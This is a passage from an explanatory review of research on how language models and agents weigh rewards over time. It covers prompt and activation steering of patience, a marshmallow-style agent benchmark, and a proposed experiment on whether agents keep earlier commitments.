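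Telling a model how to weigh time does not always work either. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models eight choices between small sums at different dates and asked for the first question at which they would wait. The prompt told the model to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others. The implied discount factor could change by at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o and some others became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, so its choices looked perfectly stable, but the instruction had no effect on them.

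Small changes of wording matter less in some tests. When Fish and colleagues added one of 36 names for the user, differences between models still explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the interest rate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices about risk. The models ranked investments consistently, but moving an option or adding a clearly worse third one changed how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This altered the choice itself only when two options were nearly tied. If choices about time behave similarly, a model could appear to reverse its preference because of the layout of the question, especially when it is nearly indifferent between the options.

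### Preferences inside the model

Researchers can also look for a preference in the activity of a model's layers, which process text in sequence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied activity from one run of Qwen3-4B into another to see which transfers changed the second run's choice. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially the part of layer 24 that combines information from different words. A simple classifier using the activity in layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term answers with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Adding a pattern of activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

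Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied a similar method to the larger Qwen3-32B. They asked it to advise someone choosing between one sum now and another later, using 768 combinations of sums and delays. On average, the unsteered model was indifferent when the later sum was 2.67 times the earlier one. Steering it towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and steering it towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Moderate steering towards the long term also improved some of its travel plans, so the effect extends beyond questions about money. Mráz and Shenk caution that the pattern they added may also carry related ideas, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent.

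These experiments show that something inside the models affects how patient their answers are, but not whether it stays the same during a task. A model's internal preference could clearly favor waiting at the first step and stopping at the twentieth.

### Choosing again as time passes

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, came closer to testing this by having agents choose repeatedly. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite earned 1 point for eating the marshmallow, which ended its run, or 2 points for waiting to the end. Each time, they told it in the prompt that another minute had passed. In 19,200 runs, 12.5 per cent of agents ate at once, another 11.6 per cent ate later and 75.9 per cent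 waited to the end.

Discounting does not explain why some agents waited at first and then ate. Every minute of waiting brings the 2 points closer, while eating is still worth 1. If waiting was the better choice at the start, it is even better later, whether the discounting is exponential or hyperbolic. These agents must have changed course for some other reason, such as chance or seeing other agents eat, which some of them could do.

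Much of the behaviour also came from roles in the prompts. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for an agent told it was a child as for one told it was an adult. When Manakina and colleagues removed the roles, nearly all the agents waited to the end. The agents never stated a plan at the start, so there is no earlier choice to compare with the later one.

No study described here compares a model's choices over time before and after reinforcement learning. The closest, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), examines choices about risk. It found that models trained to follow instructions fit standard theories of choice, while models with only their initial training, and models trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, fit none of the theories it tested. Reinforcement learning therefore need not make a model's preferences more orderly,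 but this finding may not apply to models trained on whether a long task succeeds rather than on human approval.

### A direct test

Halevy's students made a choice and then faced it again four weeks later. Researchers could test a language-model agent in the same way, using a task of the kind it was trained on. For example, the earlier coding agent can submit its draft program at turn 21, with an 80 per cent chance of success, or check it first, with a 90 per cent chance. The experiment would have three steps.

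1. At turn 1, the researchers describe the choice that will come at turn 21, with both chances of success, and the agent commits to one option.
2. The agent works until turn 21, in an environment where everything happens as the researchers said it would.
3. At turn 21, the researchers offer the choice again, with the same chances, and let the agent take either option.

The agent learns nothing relevant between the two choices, so a change can't be a response to new information. It could still be due to chance, because language models usually choose partly at random. Suppose the agent picks checking 80 per cent of the time, regardless of its earlier answer. It will then break its commitment in 32 per cent of runs, 16 per cent in each direction, without any change in its preferences. A bias towards the present would instead produce more switches from checking to submitting than from submitting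 to checking.

If the commitment stays in the transcript, the agent may keep to it only because it tends to agree with what it has already written. The researchers could avoid this by asking a copy of the agent at turn 1, letting the original continue without the question, and comparing how often the copies and the originals choose checking. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would be twice its standard error with about 40 runs of each, but a fall from 80 to 75 per cent would need about 560.

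Asking the agent at turn 21 about an identical choice at turn 41 would also help explain any switch. An agent with a constant bias towards the present would submit now but plan to check next time. An agent that now prefers to submit both times has changed its preferences in some other way. The researchers could also let some agents commit to a choice at turn 1 in return for a small penalty, which only an agent that foresees its own bias would accept.

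Finally, the researchers could run the experiment on the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and on versions trained with different rules for credit. If training shapes the agent's choices as the theory predicts, a version trained with γ equal to 1 should check at turn 21 as planned. A version trained on the sum of discounted and undiscounted credit should plan at turn 1 to check at turn 21, but submit instead when it gets there.
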